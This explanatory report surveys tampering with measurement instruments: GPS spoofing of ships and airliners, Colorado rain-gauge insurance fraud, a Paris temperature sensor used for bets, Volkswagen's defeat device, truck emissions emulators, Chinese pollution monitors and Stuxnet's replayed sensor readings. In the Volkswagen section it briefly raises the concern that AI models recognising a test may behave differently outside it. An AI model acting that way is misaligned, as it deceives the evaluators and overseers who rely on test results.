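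| Distinctive pattern only | 9 | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
| Weaker pattern | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

The team counts the 22 hotspots in the top two rows as having strong evidence of spoofing. The division between the 13 confirmed hotspots and the nine "previously undocumented" ones is rather rough, though this doesn't affect the total. One of the nine is centred on the coast at Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, where Winkel and colleagues cite earlier field observations of interference. One of the 13 is near Bangkok, but the documented spoofing offered as confirmation was around Shanghai and elsewhere in China.

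The team describes its figures as a lower bound because the method, by design, misses shifts of less than 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour, patchy interference that makes fewer than 70% of reports wrong, and anything that affects only one ship. Some of what it misses could be dangerous, such as a shift of a few hundred metres near a reef.

It is hard to say how much the strict rule leaves out. When the team counted every ship with even one anomalous report, the peak for the Gulf of Mexico hotspot rose from 13 vessels to 1,196. Many of those extra ships may have had only a bad message. But on 31 December 2024, the reported positions of almost 200 ships there jumped north, south, east or west at the same time, and the team found the same pattern in public data from a US government agency.

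The count is also a lower bound only if the flagged cases are real, and nobody has a list of true spoofing events to check them against. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security conference noted that the program's rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown. The team did test the program on 22 of the world's busiest ports, where nobody had reported spoofing, and it flagged less than 1% of ships. All 31 hotspots remained when the team moved the 5 km limit anywhere between 2 and 10 km, but only 17 remained when it raised the 70% rule to 90%.

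### Why it matters that the ships are unrelated

Comparing a ship with its neighbours works because unrelated ships rarely report false positions at the same time, whether through deceit or malfunction. If each ship independently had a one in a hundred chance of a fault in a given hour, the chance of three particular ships all having faults in that hour would be one in a million. Collusion is also unlikely, because the owners of many different ships would have to agree to fake the same thing at the same time. The typical hotspot in the Georgia Tech data contained ships of five types under 30 flags, and 72% of them moved in the same false pattern.

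Comparing ships' tracks can also help identify a ship that falsifies its own position. The sanctioned tanker Hyperion repeatedly appeared on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route had normal tracks, so the team concluded that Hyperion had probably done so.

This reasoning assumes that faults on different ships are independent, but ships that share a data feed can share its errors. SeaSpoofFinder, a free tool built by Winkel and colleagues, illustrates the problem. It collects AIS messages from shore stations and looks for implausible jumps, then keeps only those where at least two ships leave the same area, about 10 km in radius, and arrive within about 10 metres of each other. This pattern fits spoofing, which gives every receiver the same position. Even with this strict test, the tool kept flagging ships around Amsterdam in a pattern that seemed to recur daily. Winkel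 and colleagues think many of these events are faults in the data, such as positions that briefly jump back to port, and they call the tool's final results only "potential" spoofing events.

The shape of the tracks can help distinguish falsified positions from real ones. Around Kaliningrad and the Russian port of Novorossiysk, the tool found smooth, regular circles with several ships on the same circle. Off Haifa in Israel, some ships followed separate, rough circles, which Winkel and colleagues interpreted as real manoeuvres or fishing.

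### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. It was stuck for more than five weeks, and the salvage and delays cost millions of dollars. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped from its real course to a perfectly straight line.

The Georgia Tech team found the same kind of line in its older data. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier Charmous was near Port Sudan when its track shifted on to a straight false course. At least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same shift at overlapping times. The false tracks ran along the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's, to the fifth decimal place, which is a match to within about a metre. (The team puts the two events five months apart, but it was closer to four.)

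A match that close is very hard to explain by chance, and suggests that the same source was still operating in May or had started again. It is weaker evidence about why the ship ran aground. The team attributes the grounding to spoofing, but the trade-press reports it cites describe spoofing only as suspected or likely. Spoofing could plausibly have caused the grounding, because a large ship needs one or two nautical miles to stop or change course significantly, and a crew that would notice the chart placing them at an airport may not notice a smooth, straight false track in time.

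The team argues that monitoring could have warned the crew, since the hotspot existed months earlier. That seems right for this stretch of sea, if somebody had been running the analysis live. The team makes a bolder claim about Hormuz, where its data showed sustained interference more than a year before the 2026 war, and calls this "predictive". But that hotspot is centred near Abu Dhabi, more than 200 km from the strait. The team also chose both examples after the event, and a fair test would include the hotspots after which nothing happened.

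### The Gulf in 2026

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, GPS interference had affected more than 1,100 ships in the region, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*, a report by the shipping-intelligence company Windward. Ships were falsely shown at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. These false positions suggest spoofing, the use of falsified signals, although Windward, like much of the industry, calls the interference jamming.

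*Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (Couronne and Malsang, 2026) reports that the GPS equipment on many of the affected ships is probably worse than that in a mobile phone. Humphreys estimates that ship receivers are about 15 years out of date. Some use only the American satellites on a single frequency, while a phone can use four satellite systems on two or three frequencies. A captain could put a tablet with a better chip on the bridge, but insurers haven't approved such devices and might refuse to pay after a collision.

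An experienced crew will usually notice when the chart puts their ship on land, and can steer by radar and by eye. Humphreys thinks the greater danger comes from other ships' false positions. Before the war, 130 to 150 ships passed through the strait on an average day, and it is only 21 miles wide at its narrowest. When AIS falsely shows ships moving in circles, a captain cannot use it to see where they are or what they are about to do.

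Accidents have sometimes followed GPS interference without proof that the interference caused them. On 17 June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, the supertanker Front Eagle hit another tanker, the Adalynn, just outside the Strait of Hormuz, and both caught fire. S&P Global reported at the time that the cause could not be confirmed.

The interference has continued since. In September 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advisories to shipping, described it as recurring and in line with earlier reports. By 12 November, JMIC (2026) reported an increase in the Gulf. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that the interference affects up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation.

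These numbers are not clearly higher than those of the previous year. Windward counted an average of 972 affected ships a day between 15 and 18 June 2025, with a peak of 1,155. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) gave a figure of about 1,600 for the following weekend, including small craft. The count depends on how many ships are in the area as well as on the strength of the interference, because one transmitter can affect everything in range. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence of whether Iran, or anyone else, is transmitting more.

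Traffic figures have become unreliable too. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British centre that takes reports from merchant ships, counted 39 full transits of Hormuz in the week to early August, about 4% of the pre-war average. It labels the figure as derived from AIS only. In November, JMIC reported 135 crossings with US assistance in four days, or about 34 a day, while tracking data for other traffic showed between a handful and about a dozen. Ships turning off AIS probably explain more of the shortfall than spoofing does, since Iranian forces put particular pressure on ships that keep it on, according to JMIC.

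### Airliners and false terrain warnings

Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, roughly the equivalent of AIS for ships. Each broadcast includes a position-quality score from 0 to 11. EASA (2026) looks for regions where many aircraft suddenly report low scores after a long period of good signals, which suggests jamming. A counterfeit signal (spoofing) may not lower the score, so EASA also checks for impossible speeds between two positions, much as the Georgia Tech team did with ships. On 25 November 2026, EASA's list of the main affected regions over the previous week had 43 entries, with Ankara first and the Emirates second, and six of the entries were marked for spoofing.

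The best long-term figures come from IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects onboard data from more than 300 operators. GPS losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. This rate measures lost signals, so it may miss spoofing that leaves the receiver appearing to work. IATA is still developing a measure of such spoofing.

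Figures for spoofing alone are less reliable. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) shows jamming reports up 67% on 2023 and spoofing reports up 193%. RTÉ cites the same percentages but applies the 193% to interference as a whole. RTÉ also reports more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide in 2024, and suspected spoofing on more than 700 flights in the Gulf by March 2026.

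GPS interference also affects the terrain warning system on airliners, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "pull up" alarm if a crash seems close. Given a false position, the alarm may sound over open sea or fail to sound near a mountain. Pilots are trained to climb at once when they hear it, and EASA lists sudden steep climbs, uncoordinated with air traffic control, among the effects that airlines must report. Such a climb can put the aircraft in another's path. A crew that has heard several false alarms also has some reason to doubt the next one.

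According to IATA, interference can also disable the system that warns of nearby aircraft, the one that helps prevent runway overruns, and text messaging with controllers. In a significant number of cases, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover after the interference ended.

Plain jamming can be dangerous too, even when nobody is trying to harm a plane. A medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a nearby military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026).

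The industry's main defence so far is training and procedure. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future and that no quick technical fix exists for every type of aircraft. For the next three years it relies on measures such as agreed procedures for false terrain warnings, better monitoring, and ground-based radio beacons as a backup. It also suggests giving pilots an interference map, like a weather map. In July 2026 EASA (2026) added standard wording for pilots and controllers to use when discussing interference. Better receivers and antennas will mostly come after 2030, and satellite signals whose origin receivers can verify could eventually help too.

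The radio beacons give a crew a position without satellites. But the plan reports that very severe interference has also affected the flights that check and calibrate the beacons, so the backup is not fully independent of GPS.

EASA's director said that short-term steps such as raising pilots' awareness had contained the threat so far, but that more was needed (quoted in Papageorgiou, 2026, *EASA-EUROCONTROL joint Action Plan for safe operations during GNSS interference*). GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reached a similar view of the US aviation regulator in November 2026.

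European analysts have advised airlines that they need not report jamming to the authorities if it did not affect safety, because the reports had become a burden and the broadcast data give a fuller picture. They still want every spoofing event reported. A fall in jamming reports may therefore reflect this advice rather than less jamming.

### How much of this is aimed at ships and airliners?

IATA names armed forces as the biggest source of deliberate interference that affects civil aviation. They are often trying to send drones and missiles off course, since many of these navigate by satellite, but the same false signals also mislead ships and airliners. Humphreys says that Russia began using spoofers around President Putin's travels in 2016, probably to guard against drones, and that Israel used them widely in 2024 against missiles from Iran and Hezbollah.

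The Gaza coast is the clearest example of GPS falsification affecting ships as a side effect. In the winter of 2024–25, the reported positions of dozens of ships there jumped to the same spot near Queen Alia airport in Jordan, and the Georgia Tech team found that the bursts of false positions coincided with escalations in the fighting. A year later, Winkel and colleagues found that the reported positions of ships in Haifa harbour were jumping to a point near the same airport. Someone trying to mislead a ship's crew would not choose an airport, since the crew would notice at once.

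The cruise ship Astoria Grande, which sails between Russia and Turkey, repeatedly appeared to circle in the Black Sea off the Russian resort of Sochi. Russia has little to gain from confusing a ship that serves its own port.

Some interference seems aimed at civilians. *Interference in European Skies* (2025), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Lab, cites a report by six European countries that counted almost 123,000 affected flights. In it, Humphreys, who works at the lab, argues that signals from Kaliningrad and the Estonian border are more likely offensive than defensive, because they originate far from the front in Ukraine and some of the techniques seem designed to disrupt Western aviation. Ukrainian drones fly long distances, so location alone doesn't show that the signals are offensive, and the argument depends mainly on the techniques.

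Experts don't agree on what explains the circles either. Humphreys suspects that they are the default setting of some cheap spoofing devices. Winkel and colleagues suggest that someone may have designed them to resemble ordinary ship movements. The default setting seems more likely, since real ships do not all follow the same perfect circle.

Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran is responsible for the interference in the Gulf, but its purpose is unclear. Iran is both defending itself against air attack and trying to control traffic through the strait, and the same transmitter could serve both aims. AIS data can't show which aim the interference serves, because they contain the position a receiver computed, not the signal it received. Any percentage given for the share of interference deliberately aimed at civilians would be a guess.

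International law offers limited protection. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecoms, prohibits harmful interference with satellite navigation. But Humphreys notes that the rules still allow armed forces to jam or spoof signals when they see a military need, as long as they limit harm to others as far as possible.

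## How do people tamper with instruments that decide payments or penalties?

People tamper with rain gauges and exhaust monitors because somebody gains from a high or low reading, whereas GPS interference often affects ships and airliners only by accident. The simplest method is to interfere with the sensor or the air around it. Other people build machines that perform well only during a test, or send invented readings in place of the sensor's.

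### Rain gauges in Colorado

American farmers can insure grazing land against low rainfall through a subsidised federal programme. According to the Colorado Sun, which reconstructed the case from court filings and interviews, the government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four weather stations. A farmer picks two months that matter for the crop and a threshold, such as 80% of the long-term average rainfall. If the stations measure less than that, the policy pays, even if the grass grew well. Cover of $2,000 costs about $200 and the government pays half, so a farmer risks roughly $100 to collect up to $2,000. The premium isn't due until the end of the season, when the payout can cover it.

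Each hundredth of an inch of rain fills a tiny bucket in the rain gauge, which tips and closes an electrical circuit that sends a signal. Anything that keeps water out of the bucket or stops the signal produces a dry reading. A dry reading looks normal in Baca County, which gets only 16 to 17 inches of rain and snow a year.

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle near Springfield, in south-east Colorado. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, they and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or detached the bucket. Jagers usually laid a plough's disc blade over a gauge in Lamar.

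The insurance depended on total rainfall at several stations over two months, so they had to keep tampering with gauges through many storms and over a wide area. Esch's farmhand, Mark Fox, had his own group of gauges to cover before it rained. Jagers's son put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge in March 2017, and when he came back after the storm the pan was gone. By the end of June the conspirators had collected about $3 million.

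Two government agencies had noticed different signs of the scheme. Staff at the National Weather Service saw storm clouds pass over gauges that recorded nothing, and technicians filed more than a dozen repair reports about cut wires, silicone plugs and baking pans. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional office, at first suspected the equipment. She told The Colorado Sun that it "really did not occur" to her or her staff that people were responsible. Meanwhile, investigators at the Department of Agriculture had seen warning signs in the insurance claims and contacted the weather service in early 2017.

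Investigators could see from the insurance records who had profited, but they couldn't tell who had cheated, because any farmer with a policy in the same squares would also have collected for the fake drought, perhaps without knowing about it. They needed someone from inside the scheme, such as Fox. From January 2019, Fox demanded bail money from Esch in return for silence, first $3,000, then $10,000, and at one point $21 million. Esch paid several times and wrote affidavits for Fox to sign denying any tampering. In December 2020, Fox became the official whistleblower in a federal lawsuit, which entitled him to a share of whatever the government recovered.

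Jagers's son agreed in 2021 to wear a hidden microphone, but he pointed it out to the man he was supposed to record.

Prosecutors indicted the two farmers in May 2023, and both pleaded guilty. Esch served two months in prison and Jagers six. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims, without admitting anything beyond their guilty pleas. Fox had died by then, after escaping from a county jail, and his estate received about $500,000. He had told the government that the tampering went back to at least 2010, but prosecutors faced time limits on the older claims, so the full cost is unknown.

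### A temperature sensor at a Paris airport

On the betting site Polymarket, people can bet on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* that until April 2026 these bets depended on a single sensor run by Météo-France, the national weather service, near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport.

At about seven in the evening on 6 April, that sensor jumped to 22°C after averaging 18°C that afternoon. It jumped again on 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C that afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

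One bettor won $14,000 on the first day and another bet won $20,000 on the second, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* gives more detail on the second. An anonymous trader staked $119, about 20 times their usual bet, made a profit of $21,398 and later deleted the account. (Mealha puts the second spike on 19 April, but that was the day Polymarket stopped using the sensor, so the dates have probably been mixed up.)

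A daily maximum is unusually easy to falsify. If $m(t)$ is the reading at time $t$, the bet depends on

$$M = \max_t m(t),$$

so a few minutes of false heat are enough, and nothing that happens during the rest of the day can undo them. Had the bets depended on the average over 24 hours, a spike of 5°C lasting 12 minutes would have moved the result by only $5 \times 12/1440$, or about 0.04°C. The Colorado farmers had to block rain for months to achieve something similar.

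The evidence of tampering is strong. The French firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the second spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches the station for insurance clients, noticed that humidity fell sharply at the same time. That fits local heating, since warm air can hold more water vapour. Heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. Someone who had altered the temperature figure in a computer would have had to alter the humidity too. Météo-France also referred to "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" in a statement quoted by DL News.

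None of this shows what the heat source was. The popular story that someone used a battery-powered hair dryer began as online speculation among weather enthusiasts and bettors, who also suggested a cigarette lighter, and nobody has confirmed either.

Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national anti-cybercrime office, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. In July, ANJ had internet providers block Polymarket's website. It complained that the site did not check its users' identities, which presumably makes the winners harder to trace. At the end of August, Météo-France said the investigation was still going on, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming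 to a Weather App Near You* (2026). No court has ruled on the case, and the winners may have had nothing to do with the spikes.

Polymarket did not cancel the bets or refund the losers. It switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, which bettors could also tamper with. The switch did at least remove the betting incentive to tamper with the station at Charles de Gaulle, whose readings pilots and controllers use for take-offs and landings.

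### Spreading a payment over more than one reading

Bets on the price of Bitcoin provide better evidence of what happens when money depends on a single reading. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, was about 50% higher in the last ten seconds of each window than before the launch. The price then partly moved back. News about Bitcoin would have moved the price permanently, so the reversal suggests that somebody was pushing it.

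The pushes changed who won. A side with a 90 to 100% chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when unusually heavy late trading went against it. Dai and colleagues considered whether the late trades were honest hedging by people who had sold the contracts, but rejected this explanation because a seller has almost nothing left to hedge when a bet is nearly decided.

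(These prices were not false in the way that a heated thermometer is. The traders really did move the market for a few seconds, so the reading was accurate and the thing it measured had changed.)

In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average, which soon covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the windows with heavy late trading in the 79 days before the change, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The fall somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the accounts were chosen for having profited before the change, and some had probably just been lucky. But luck can't explain why the burst of late trading also largely disappeared.

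A one-minute average would not have filtered out a 12-minute temperature spike. Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, has tried comparing instruments instead. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) describes Kalshi's earlier system, in which each temperature bet on an American city depended on the official report for one named station. In August 2026 Kalshi switched to The Weather Company, which compares each reading with nearby stations and a weather model and discards physically implausible values.

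That check should catch a five-degree jump that no neighbouring station shows. It would be less likely to catch half a degree added on a hot afternoon, which could still move a reading across the threshold between two bets. The money at stake is also growing. Claims Journal reports that trading in Kalshi's weather and climate contracts was on track to reach $1.1 billion a year.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

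The Colorado and Paris instruments belonged to public weather services, and the people suspected of tampering with them were outsiders. In vehicle emissions testing, the company being tested builds the machine that produces the readings.

American regulators approve a new car partly on the basis of a laboratory test, in which the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed, published schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed with the help of a defeat device, in this case software that worked out whether the car was being tested. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The test was easy to recognize because the speeds were known in advance and a car on rollers hardly needs steering.

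During a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The laboratory's instruments correctly measured what the cars emitted during the test. The worry is that AI models that can recognise a test will also behave differently outside it.

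Volkswagen admitted in its US plea agreement that its engineers had realised they could not build a diesel that met the new American emissions limits and also attracted enough customers. One of the systems that clean the exhaust burns extra fuel and wears out sooner when it runs fully, and another uses up a fluid that the owner has to refill. When parts of the exhaust system began to fail, engineers suspected that the cause was some cars staying in test mode on ordinary roads, so they added the steering-wheel check to make the software better at distinguishing tests from normal driving.

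Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted to show that cleaner diesels were possible. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in the boots of three cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The engineers' 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory.

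The comparison with the laboratory matters because high emissions on the road can have innocent causes, such as hills, cold weather and hard acceleration. The BMW shows that a diesel could control its emissions on similar roads, and the laboratory results show that the Volkswagens' equipment worked when it was switched on. The road tests still did not prove intent, and Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars for a software update that made little difference, and confessed only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

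About half a million cars in the US and up to 11 million worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the US and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

### False exhaust readings in trucks

Truck owners can cheat after the vehicle has passed its tests. A modern diesel truck sprays a urea solution, sold in Europe as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Sensors send readings of the fluid level and the remaining nitrogen oxides to the engine's computer. If the fluid runs out or the system breaks, the computer reduces the engine's power until someone fixes the problem.

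An owner who wants to save on fluid and repairs can fit a small device called an emulator. It connects to the truck's internal network and sends the messages a working system would send, so the computer registers a full tank and clean exhaust while the system is switched off. This works for much the same reason that false AIS messages do. The network was designed on the assumption that messages from connected parts are genuine, and nothing in an ordinary message proves which part sent it.

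British inspectors searched 3,735 lorries at five sites between August and November 2017 and found emissions cheat devices on 293 of them, or about one in 13. If they picked out lorries that already looked suspicious, the share among all lorries would be lower. In the US, owners more commonly reprogram the engine's computer or remove the emissions controls. The EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had done this to more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about ten years, roughly 15% of those sold with the controls.

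The truck's own diagnostic system is no help in finding an emulator, because it reads the same false messages as the engine's computer. Researchers at Heidelberg University have instead followed trucks in a car that samples the exhaust plume. The plume thins out as it mixes with the surrounding air, so they use the ratio

$$r = \frac{\Delta \text{NO}_x}{\Delta \text{CO}_2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the amount above the background level. Mixing dilutes both gases equally and leaves $r$ unchanged. A high ratio could also come from a cold engine or an honest breakdown, so an inspector still has to stop the truck and look for the device.

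### Pollution monitors in China

Chinese cities have to meet air-quality targets, and the careers of local officials depend partly on the results. For years the cities also reported the measurements themselves. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined the figures cities reported between 2001 and 2010. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or lower. In about half the cities, the data had a suspicious break at 100, with more days just inside the limit than normal variation in weather and traffic would explain.

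From 2013, China's central government introduced monitors that sent their readings to Beijing automatically. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared pollution figures from just before and just after each city switched to the new monitors. Reported levels of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35%. Satellite measurements showed no such rise, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. Some of the 35% may reflect differences between the old and new equipment, but local officials had probably been reporting the air as much cleaner than it was.

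Once they could no longer edit the figures, some officials tampered with the monitors. In Xi'an in early 2016, staff of a district environment office repeatedly stuffed cotton yarn into the air inlet of a monitoring station. The station belonged to the national network and they were not supposed to have access to it, but the head of the local monitoring office had kept a key when the station moved and memorised the password to its computer. In 2017 a court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system, although the cotton was in the air inlet and not the computer, and gave them sentences of up to one year and ten months. Météo-France's complaint about its thermometer in Paris used similar wording. In both cases the false value enters at the sensor and the rest of the system works as intended, so a digitally signed reading can still be wrong.

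In 2018, China's environment ministry announced that people acting for the environment chief of the city of Linfen had interfered with six national monitoring stations more than a hundred times in a year, by blocking the inlets or spraying water around them. A court sentenced 16 people, including the chief, who got two years.

Factories can tamper with monitors more easily than city officials can, because the monitors in their chimneys are on their own property. After a surprise inspection by the ministry in March 2021, courts in Tangshan jailed 47 people from four steel companies for falsifying emissions data.

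Court cases cover only people who were caught. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) looks for a wider pattern by comparing chimney monitor reports with satellite measurements. After stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect for existing coal plants in July 2014, the concentrations reported by the monitors fell by about 14% on average. Satellite measurements broadly agreed in regions with looser limits. In the regions with the strictest limits, the reported fall was larger, but the satellite measurements did not show a matching fall.

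One would expect this pattern if plants that could not meet the limits falsified their readings. It doesn't identify particular plants, because a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over a wide area, including emissions from nearby steelworks and household stoves.

### When tampering pays

The cases differ in who could get to the instrument, what a false reading was worth and what other measurements existed.

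| Case | Who could reach the instrument | Value of false readings | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado rain gauges | Anyone, at remote sites | About $3 million in a season | Storms seen by forecasters |
| Paris sensor (suspected) | Unknown; it stood near the airport's edge | About $34,000 over two days | Nearby weather stations |
| Volkswagen | The manufacturer | Approval to sell about half a million cars in the US | None on the road until 2014 |
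| Truck emulators | The owner | Savings on fluid and repairs | Exhaust plume |
| Chinese monitors | Local officials, factory staff | Met targets, avoided fines | Satellites |

A cheat who thinks only about money will go ahead if the gain $G$ exceeds the cost of tampering $c$ plus the expected penalty, which is the chance $q$ of being caught multiplied by the loss $L$ if that happens:

$$G > c + qL.$$

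In Colorado the conspirators gained about $3 million, and the two farmers later agreed to pay $6.6 million. If we ignore prison and assume the tools cost almost nothing, the scheme was profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 45%. The chance was probably well below that at the start. Stark had never seen another case of gauge tampering in 31 years at the weather service.

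Averaging readings over time or across several stations raises $c$ because the cheat has to do more work. Adding another instrument raises $q$, but only if somebody compares the readings. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years mainly because hardly anyone measured diesel emissions on American roads. In Paris, the comparison was quick because hobbyists, rival bettors and an insurance specialist were watching the same station for their own reasons.

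Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, quickly noticed the first temperature spike and reported it to Météo-France, but this did not help the people who lost money. Polymarket continued to take bets on the same sensor, and nine days later its reading jumped again.

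## How can an attacker show plant operators normal readings during an attack?

The rain gauge readings in Colorado determined who got paid, but they didn't control any equipment. In an industrial plant, a controller, which is a small computer attached to the machinery, uses sensor readings to run it, for example by opening a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The same readings also go to screens in the control room and to programs that raise alarms. Operators can't see inside the pipe, so they mostly rely on the screens. Someone who takes over the controller can therefore damage the equipment while sending the control room readings that look normal.

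### Stuxnet at Natanz

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant spun uranium gas at high speed in thousands of centrifuges, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. The centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge and let the rest keep running. If the gas pressure then rose too far, an exhaust valve opened to release gas.

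*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains how the earliest known version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the centrifuges. The malicious code sat inside the controller, between the sensors and the plant's own program, and normally passed readings and commands along unchanged. *Stuxnet 0.5 The Missing Link*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes the next steps. The code waited until the plant had been running steadily, which could take about 30 days, and then took 21 snapshots of the sensor readings, one second apart. It then closed valves so that gas kept entering the cascades but could not leave, and fed the recorded readings back in a loop.

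The plant's own program, screens and alarms kept running on the recorded readings. Commands the program sent to the valves had no effect.

The attackers had to deal with the exhaust valves separately because each had its own small pressure controller. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that they changed the controllers' calibration so that any pressure registered as normal. The valves then stayed shut while the real pressure rose.

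Pressure fluctuates constantly, so a recording looks more natural than a constant reading. But one phase of the attack could last up to two hours, long enough for a 21-second loop to repeat more than 300 times. A program that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier would have found an exact match every time, which noisy sensors almost never produce.

The attackers released a later version in 2009 that changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it commanded the centrifuges to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again, which took 50 minutes.

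Analysts disagree about what the operators would have seen during these speed changes. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), Stuxnet recorded the normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this a common misconception. He says that only the valve attack replayed readings, and that the speed attack suspended the plant's program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. The two accounts may partly describe different components, since the dossier places the playback in software on the Windows computer connected to the controller. The operators would probably not have noticed a difference, because rotor speed stays constant in normal running and a frozen value would look right.

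Langner points out that staff in the hall might have heard the change in rotor speed if they had taken off their ear protection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond suggest in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the rotors may have slowed by less than a fifth in the 50 minutes, which would have been harder to hear.

### Discovery and disputed damage

Stuxnet was discovered by an antivirus firm, not through unusual readings. Somebody submitted the first version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian firm, found the later version, which was much easier to spot because it spread by itself and exploited several previously unknown flaws in Windows.

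The later version contained remnants of the valve attack, but they were incomplete and never ran. In 2011 the dossier could only speculate that the attack had once been active, although a complete version had been in the scanning service's collection for more than three years. Langner thinks the earlier version might have gone undiscovered without the later one.

The published analyses prove what the attackers built, but not what happened at Natanz. The number of controllers Stuxnet infected is not publicly known, so there is no public proof that an operator there ever saw replayed readings. Iran's president did say in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

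Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 then installed. International inspectors found 11 of the 18 cascades in one part of the plant disconnected. Officials said up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, which would be around 200 in three months, so something unusual probably happened. But Albright and colleagues could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges as the cause. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same months.

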